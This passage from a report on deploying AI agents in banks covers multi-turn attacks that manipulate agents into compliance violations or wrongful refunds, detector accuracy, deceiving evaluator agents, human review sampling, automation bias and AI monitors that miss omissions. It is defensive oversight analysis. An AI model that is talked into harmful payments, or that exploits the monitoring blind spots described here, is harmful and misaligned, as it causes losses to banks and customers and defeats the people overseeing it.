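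Across 22 models, the average number of compliance violations was about 2.6 times as high in the second turn as in the first. Conversations about the abuse of access had the worst results, with the average rising from 0.25 violations in the first turn to 0.95 in the second and 1.40 in the fourth. Ding and colleagues attribute this to how readily the models accept users' claims about who they are.

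Good results on single messages didn't carry over to longer conversations. GPT-5 scored 99.9 out of 100 on single messages that tested application security, but 44.6 in the longer conversations about access. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest in those conversations, at 61.9. The two tests use different scoring rules, so the gap between GPT-5's scores doesn't precisely measure the decline. Other language models did the scoring, but they agreed fairly well with human experts on a sample.

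The tests also involved conversations, not completed payments, and a model can break a compliance rule by explaining too much without moving any money. The researchers stopped at four turns because longer conversations might have exceeded some models' capacity, so the results don't show what a customer could achieve in 20 turns.

Once a model had broken a rule, it tended to break the same rule again. A bank could therefore end the conversation, or pass it to a person, the first time the agent breaks a rule. It could also count each customer's refused requests across conversations, because a customer could otherwise start over in a new chat.

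### Software that looks for attacks

Banks can add a detector, a separate model that reads the conversation and flags likely attacks. Yang and colleagues tried three general-purpose detectors on FinVault:

| Detector | Attacks flagged | Honest requests flagged |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA Guard 4 | 61.1% | 29.9% |
| LLaMA Guard 3 | 37.4% | 43.9% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 22.1% | 12.2% |

LLaMA Guard 3 was more likely to flag an honest request than an attack. LLaMA Guard 4 did better, but would still be hard to use where attacks are rare. If 10 of a bank's 10,000 daily requests were attacks, LLaMA Guard 4 would flag about six of them along with nearly 3,000 honest requests. Staff would have to review about 500 flagged requests for each attack they found.

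A detector designed for finance may do better. Jiang and Wu (2026) propose one called FinSec in *Conversations Risk Detection LLMs in Financial Agents via Multi-Stage Generative Rollout*. FinSec's four layers look for patterns like those that lead to a suspicious activity report, simulate how the conversation might continue, use a language model to assess the meaning of the whole exchange, and combine the results into one risk score.

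FinSec reached an F1 score of 90.13%, which is 6 to 14 percentage points above the systems it was compared with. F1 is high only when a detector finds most of the unsafe conversations and most of what it flags is unsafe. Jiang and Wu also report an attack success rate of 9.09%, but they calculate it from the attacks that FinSec's layers identified, weighted by layer and attack type. The rate therefore doesn't mean that 9% of attacks led to a harmful payment, and it isn't comparable with the rates for DTap or FinVault.

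Jiang and Wu chose FinSec's underlying model using the finance part of R-Judge, a set of agent conversations that people had labelled as safe or unsafe. Unsafe conversations are probably much rarer in a bank's own traffic, so FinSec would produce more false alarms there for each attack it finds, and a bank would need to test it on that traffic. Greater caution can also add false alarms. In the same study, Claude Opus 4 caught every case in which an agent had caused a risk without being attacked, but it also flagged about half of the safe conversations.

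### When agents deal with other agents

Mao and colleagues sort the threats to agents that handle money into five groups: agent integrity, transaction authorisation, trust between agents, market manipulation and regulatory compliance. Their survey is mostly about blockchains and payments between programs, but all five kinds of threat could affect a bank.

DTap's finance tasks include market manipulation and the evasion of reporting rules. These tests mostly attack one agent at a time and cover trust between agents less. Mao and colleagues describe a commercial protocol in which one agent pays another through escrow, which holds the money until an evaluator agent judges whether the seller has delivered. A seller who deceives the evaluator gets paid even if the buyer's agent works perfectly. A second agent acting as the checker in a maker-checker process has the same weakness.

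### What each view would stop

None of these benchmarks compared the three views directly. Their results still give some idea of where each arrangement would help:

| Harm | A person decides every case | Approval depends on risk | Fixed rules outside the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| False clearance of the importer | Stops it if the analyst checks the papers as well as the agent's summary | The same, unless the bank lets the agent accept customers who look low-risk | Stop it if an official register contradicts the papers, but not if the forgery is consistent |
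| Refund to the wrong card | Stops it if the reviewer compares the cards | Stops it if a change of card triggers a review | Stop it by taking the card details from the payment record |
| $40 refund that isn't owed | Stops it if the reviewer sees through the claim | Doesn't stop it, because the amount is below the limit | Stop it only if a record contradicts the claim |
| Deposits missing from a SAR draft | Stops it if the investigator goes back to the bank's records | The same | Stop it if every deposit behind the alert must appear in the draft |

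Requiring human approval keeps a manipulated agent from acting alone, but the reviewer may be looking at a file the attacker has already influenced. Approval therefore helps most when the reviewer has another source of information.

The second view is weakest against deliberate attacks, because people who know the limit can stay below it. If a shopper has a 5% chance of talking the agent into an $80 refund on each attempt and can try 20 times, the chance of at least one success is about 64%. A firm would have to limit the number of attempts as well as the amounts.

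Policy gates seem to work best for money movement. Many of the most successful attacks in DTap changed the size or direction of an action the user had requested, and software can check those details if it has a reliable record of the request. The check is harder if the only record is a loosely worded message. Gates also can't detect a plausible lie about a broken kettle or the source of a customer's wealth, so there is a better case for human judgment on such claims.

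### A test on a live workflow

A bank could settle much of this by placing test attacks in its real queues. Its security staff would create fictitious applicants, shoppers and suppliers, some honest and some hostile. The bank would run the same cases through three versions of the process: one in which a person approves every action, one with approval based on risk, and one with a policy gate. Reviewers would know that tests take place but not which cases are tests.

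Payments would go to accounts that the bank controls, and the bank would have to stop every test SAR before submission so that no false report reached the authorities. For each version, it would record:

- the share of attacks in which at least one harmful action took effect, including those in which the agent later refused;
- the money lost and the time until someone noticed;
- the number of honest cases that the controls delayed or blocked.

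The attackers should be able to learn from failure and try again, and the bank could pay them for each success so that they persist. It should count results by attacker as well as by attempt, because an attacker who fails 99 times can still commit a large theft on the next attempt. If 300 independent attackers all failed against one version of the agent, the bank could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of attackers with similar skill, time and access would succeed. The bank would need to repeat the test whenever it changed the model, the framework or the agent's tools.

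## Whether human reviewers catch an agent's mistakes

A person who approves an agent's actions prevents only the mistakes they notice. A bank where people decide every case relies entirely on reviewers noticing mistakes, and a bank that requires approval based on risk relies on them for its most serious cases. A policy gate also passes doubtful requests to a person. FIS's agent can't close a case until an analyst confirms, but this doesn't ensure that the analyst has checked the agent's work.

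Systems outside finance commonly rely on people too. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems in 26 fields, in which 74% of the systems relied mainly on human evaluation.

### Why a reviewer may approve a wrong answer

Automation bias can make people miss problems that a system doesn't flag, or act on its wrong advice. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), both happened with older automated systems in settings such as aviation. At a bank, an analyst might never check who else pays the furniture importer's recipients abroad, because the agent didn't mention any other payers. The analyst might also accept that the eight cash deposits come from seasonal trade because the agent suggested it.

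Whether people correct an AI system's mistakes seems to depend heavily on how much effort it takes. The same report describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if the correction took extra work, or if they already thought well of AI. An analyst may be tempted to let mistakes stand for the same reason, since disagreeing with a draft takes more work than confirming it.

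The evidence for automation bias is weaker among experts doing their own jobs. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine used online crowd workers, who had no stake in the task and earned more by rushing. All four that found no bias used experts on realistic tasks. Results from crowd workers may therefore not apply well to trained analysts, although an analyst with a long queue also has a reason to rush.

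Training may help as well. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), a sample from West Point, the American military academy, had about 60% lower odds than the general public of following wrong AI advice on easy identification tasks. The true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 80%.

### What a good draft can hide

When an agent's draft of a suspicious activity report links to the bank's records, the analyst can easily check what the draft says, and so spends time on that rather than on looking for what it omits. If an importer made eight deposits and the draft lists only six, each with a correct link, the draft will look thoroughly checked despite the two missing deposits.

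A better screen may not help reviewers catch more of an agent's mistakes. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies in which people checked the work of an agent that operates a computer. With a standard display of the agent's steps and summaries, they missed small errors that had large effects. The researchers then built a screen that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate. A bank that judged such a screen by speed and staff satisfaction would mistakenly conclude that it worked.

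Explanations can also help people catch one kind of error while making another harder to spot. AFIA's *FCA releases Research Note on the role of AI in credit decisions* describes an experiment in which consumers looked for mistakes in credit decisions. Listing the data the algorithm had used made wrong data harder to spot but helped people challenge faulty logic. Bank staff know more about credit than consumers do, so the result may not apply to them.

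### Experiments with professionals

Some of the best evidence for human review comes from lending. *The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) reports a field experiment in which evaluators reviewed an algorithm's loan recommendations. Only some of the evaluators could see the main factors behind each recommendation. In Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), Lu explains that the algorithm was already highly accurate, and that the gains came from a small set of cases when its factors seemed to contradict each other and the evaluators overrode it.

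Evaluators who saw the factors didn't override much more often, but their overrides were better. They wrongly rejected fewer borrowers without a significant increase in risky approvals. Frequent disagreement made decisions worse. Lu doesn't give the size of these effects. It is also unclear how well the result applies to language models, because a fluent draft may contain no contradiction for an analyst to notice.

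*Second Opinions* uses data from LendingClub, an American online lender that randomly selected some borrowers for verification by staff. LendingClub charged those borrowers higher interest rates than others with identical visible credit profiles, and the staff's adjustments predicted defaults beyond what the AI had predicted. The reviewers therefore added information, perhaps because verification turned up facts that weren't in the credit profile.

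Reviewers can also make things worse by ignoring good advice. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany in 2023. Each participant saw 12 pairs of applicants for a loan or a job, chose one from each pair, and earned more if the chosen applicant performed well. One group had no AI, a second had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans.

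The researchers told the third group that relying on their AI could lead them to discriminate. The group still followed it as often as the second group followed the fair AI, and their choices shifted against women and Italians. But neither group followed its AI very closely. Even when the AI's recommendation clearly favored one applicant, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and they earned no more than the group without AI. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias.

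The better evidence on detection rates comes from other fields. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's assessments of teaching videos, including some assessments with planted errors. They caught 44% of the errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct assessments. They caught 51% of the errors in which the AI reported something that wasn't there and 40% of the omissions.

This suggests that omissions are somewhat harder to catch, but the evidence is mixed. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier test in which physicians caught omissions from medical notes about as often as outright errors.

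### A thousand alerts a day

No one in these experiments reviewed AML alerts, so the 70% catch rate in this example is a guess. Suppose an agent closes 1,000 alerts a day and 30 of the closures are wrong. Reviewing all of them at six minutes each takes 100 hours, which would occupy more than 12 analysts for eight hours without a break. At a 70% catch rate, the analysts would find 21 of the wrong closures and miss nine.

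If the analysts review a random tenth, the work takes only ten hours. The sample contains about three errors, and they catch two. About 28 errors pass, but the bank learns roughly how often the agent is wrong and may find a pattern to search for.

With risk-based sampling, the analysts spend the same ten hours on the 100 alerts that seem most likely to hide something, such as those with a lot of cash or wires to unfamiliar countries. The result depends on how many of the errors are among those 100:

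| What the analysts review | Hours | Errors caught | Errors that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every alert | 100 | 21 | 9 |
| A random 100 | 10 | About 2 | About 28 |
| The riskiest 100, if they contain 18 of the errors | 10 | About 13 | About 17 |
| The riskiest 100, if they contain one of the errors | 10 | Fewer than 1 | About 29 |

The last row shows what happens when the errors are in alerts that look safe. An extra zero in the importer's expected receipts, for example, would put its alert near the bottom. If an agent makes the same mistake in many files, nearly all its errors can end up in low-ranked alerts. The bank then catches fewer errors than it would by reviewing a random sample, and it doesn't find out because nobody opens those alerts.

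It is safer for the analysts to review a mixture, such as the 80 riskiest alerts and a random 20 of the other 920. If the ranking works and the top 80 contain 16 errors, the analysts catch about 11 of them a day, plus about one error every five working days in the random 20. If the ranking has failed and 29 of the errors are in the other 920, they catch one every two or three days in the random 20. Within a month or two, the bank should notice that the alerts ranked as safe contain more errors than expected.

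*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates a similar choice in SNAP, the American food assistance programme. When the AI flagged 60% of the errors it could detect, 17 jurisdictions met their target if staff reviewed only flagged cases, and 25 did if staff also did ordinary reviews of unflagged ones. When the AI flagged every error it could detect, the numbers were 21 and 27. Only the ordinary reviews could find the kinds of error that the AI could not detect.

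### When errors become rare

If the analysts did only as well as the experts in *EduPanel*, who had a lower catch rate, they would miss 17 errors even if they reviewed all 1,000 alerts. They would also object to 97 correct closures.

The catch rate may also fall as the agent improves. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out that human inspectors miss a disproportionate share of rare targets. An analyst who reviews ten alerts an hour encounters an error about every three hours if the agent gets 30 in 1,000 wrong, but only about every 33 hours, or four working days, if it gets three in 1,000 wrong. In Dell'Acqua's model in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, people have less reason to pay attention as AI improves, so a better algorithm can make the combined result of human and AI worse.

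A lower catch rate doesn't necessarily let more errors through if the agent also makes fewer of them. If errors fell from 30 a day to 3 and the catch rate fell from 70% to 20%, two or three errors a day would pass instead of nine. But the bank would still be spending 100 hours a day on review, to catch an average of 0.6 errors. At $50 an hour, each error caught would cost more than $8,000, up from about $240.

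### The pressure to review less

In the customer-service example from McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off*, oversight makes up 70–75% of the variable cost, and tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for, make up 20–25%. Review is therefore an obvious place for a bank to save money. Halving it would cut the variable cost by about 36%, compared with about 11% for halving token spending.

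Banks are already looking for savings. Bautzer's *Banks seek to rein in soaring AI agent costs, McKinsey says* reports McKinsey's estimate that spending on tokens could easily reach 20% of banks' total labour costs. McKinsey advises firms to redesign their workflows so that fewer cases need attention, and to simplify reviews. A screen that shows the bank's records next to the draft might cut a review from six minutes to four without weakening it. But a cost report doesn't show missed errors, so cutting the review to one minute would look even better on it, even if reviewers missed more.

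In customer onboarding, McKinsey expects risk and functional experts to review only 10–20% of an agent's runs. For a European bank, that could be too few from July 2027, when the law will require meaningful human intervention in every decision to accept or refuse a customer. According to The Tribune, McKinsey's October report treats less frequent checking in regulated work as a decision about compliance and risk as well as efficiency.

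McKinsey has also estimated that one person can supervise 20 or more agents, which leaves at most 24 minutes per agent in an eight-hour day. If each agent closed 1,000 alerts a day, the supervisor would have less than a second and a half per alert. McKinsey intends the supervisor to handle only exceptions, so the bank depends on whatever identifies those exceptions.

### Approval rates and planted errors

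The easiest remedy is to track how often and how fast each reviewer approves. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) explains that a single decision rarely proves automation bias, because showing a psychological bias usually takes many data points. The paper suggests checking the times of decisions for signs of inattention. An analyst who repeatedly approves 40-payment files in 20 seconds probably isn't reading them, though one who knows about the check can leave each file open longer.

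A lower approval rate doesn't necessarily mean that a reviewer catches more errors. Suppose 30 of an agent's 1,000 closures are wrong. A perfect reviewer would approve 97% of the closures. One who catches 70% of the errors and never rejects a correct closure would approve about 98%. One who performs like the experts in *EduPanel* would approve about 89%, and so would seem the most careful of the three despite catching the fewest errors.

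A bank can measure the catch rate directly by planting errors. It adds closures it knows are wrong to the queue, without telling reviewers which ones they are, and removes them before they take effect. With 100 planted errors, which take ten hours to review, it can measure a catch rate of about 70% to within nine percentage points either way. Planting also makes errors more common in the queue, which might keep reviewers alert, but the experiments above used planted errors to measure detection and didn't test whether planting them improves it.

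The errors used to test reviewers have to resemble the agent's own. A timeline with two deposits missing is a better test than a date in the wrong century. The bank should also check what reviewers do about the errors they notice. The experts in *EduPanel* changed their own ratings in 21% of cases where the AI was wrong and 17% where it was right, so they often recognised a bad assessment without acting on it.

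### Blind reviews and first impressions

Planted errors test only whether reviewers catch the kinds of mistake someone thought to plant. A blind second review, in which the reviewer sees neither the draft nor the first decision, can also find unexpected mistakes. If two reviewers each caught 70% of the errors independently, only about three of the 30 would get past both. A second reviewer who sees the draft and the first approval is much less independent, as Citibank found when three people approved its mistaken payment to Revlon's lenders. A full blind review takes far longer than six minutes, so banks can probably do it only for a sample and for the most serious decisions.

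A bank could also have analysts record a decision before they see the agent's. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a tissue sample, then saw an AI's advice and could change their answer. In 560 assessments, they switched from a wrong answer to a right one 29 times after seeing the advice, and from a right answer to a wrong one 38 times, or about 7% of all assessments. The share is higher among cases where the advice was wrong, since only those could mislead anyone. Recording an answer first therefore doesn't fully protect people from bad advice, but it lets the bank see when the advice changed someone's mind, which it can't tell from an ordinary approval.

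Having the analyst decide before seeing the agent's draft gives up much of the time saved, because the analyst has to look at the evidence without help first. A first decision can also entrench the analyst's own prejudices, as the experiment by Gaudeul and colleagues suggests. A compromise is to show the analyst the raw payments for two minutes, ask for "close" or "escalate", and then show the draft. If the analyst's decision differed from the draft's, the alert would go to a fuller review.

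### AI monitors

An AI monitor is a second model that checks the agent's work and refers doubtful cases to people. Its main appeal is that it can read all 1,000 alerts. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* reports that the board, in its June draft, expected such monitoring to become necessary as the number of agents grows, because an agent can take hundreds of steps and make a mistake at any of them.

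The test closest to finance is in *Counting the Bandages* (2026), where Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed AI-written drafts about company accounts and could look up single lines in the companies' financial statements. With no lookups, it caught none of the planted errors. It caught 32% with one lookup, 48% with three and 100% with nine, which was enough to check every line. A monitor that only reads the draft may therefore be useless, even if the same model does very well with access to the records. Figures are the easy case, though, because ordinary software can compare them too.

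Performance also varies widely between monitors. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tested AI systems on errors inserted into scientific papers. Two specialised models caught fewer than 3% of the errors, while the best systems caught up to 84% of one broad class. A bank would have to test its own monitor with planted errors, as it would test its staff.

The main objection to AI monitors is that they may share the agent's errors. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in psychology papers for AI systems to find. The best system caught 71 and the worst 30, but together they caught 93, so using several systems helps because they miss different errors. The seven that every system missed were all omissions. Litvak didn't count false alarms, which would probably increase with each system added.

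Fox and colleagues found that AI monitors that compare medical notes with transcripts of the consultations also struggle to detect omissions. They gave each monitor two versions of a note and measured how often it rated the flawed one lower, where 0.5 is chance. Across eight designs, the results ranged from 0.79 to 0.94 for false additions and changes, but only from 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions. Rewording the instructions didn't help much. Detection improved when the monitor first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. One version of this method caught 36.9% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the good ones.

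For the importer, the monitor would list the deposits in the bank's records and check whether each appears in the draft. If it performed equally well on the 1,000 alerts, it would flag about 11 of the 30 errors, along with about 60 correct closures. Analysts could review those 71 cases in about seven hours and would catch about eight errors, compared with two from ten hours of random sampling, but about 22 errors would still go undetected.

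Even a monitor that uses a different model from the agent's can't correct a wrong record if both models rely on it. Suppose 20 of the agent's 30 errors come from wrong figures in KYC files, and the monitor reads the same files. It might catch nine of the other ten errors and none of the 20. A test with errors planted only in the drafts would show a catch rate of 90%, but the rate on the agent's actual errors would be 30%. The monitor needs evidence that the agent didn't use, such as the customer's original application.

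Checking how the agent worked can also help. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing output alone doesn't reliably catch agents' errors, and that people need to supervise agents while they run. Software could at least check the agent's log to see whether it searched for other customers who pay the importer's recipients, because the draft wouldn't show that the agent had skipped this search.

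People also have to act on a monitor's warnings. Auditors are less likely to follow up red flags from data tests they didn't help develop, according to AlphaGalileo's *Study Finds Blind Spot for Auditors Who Use Tech-Based Fraud Tests*. A bank might therefore involve its analysts in choosing what the monitor looks for. Analysts could also rely on the monitor too much and stop looking closely at anything it has passed.

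### A trial of the approval step

A bank could measure what human review adds by randomly assigning alerts to groups that handle them differently. In one group, the agent's decision would stand. In others, an analyst would approve the agent's draft, record a decision before seeing the draft, review only what a monitor flags, or work without an agent. Each group would include real alerts and planted errors. Investigators working blind would recheck a random sample of the real alerts, including closures that nobody had questioned, and the bank would reopen any case found to have been decided wrongly.

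For each group, the bank would count the wrong decisions that took effect, the correct decisions that reviewers overturned, and the hours spent. It should count omissions separately. With about 90 planted errors in each group, the bank would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a difference between catch rates of 50% and 70%.

The bank would also need to repeat the trial with each new agent, because accuracy alone is a poor guide to how much review an agent needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one system needed people to review 29.6% of its cases, while the other needed them to review 39.2%.
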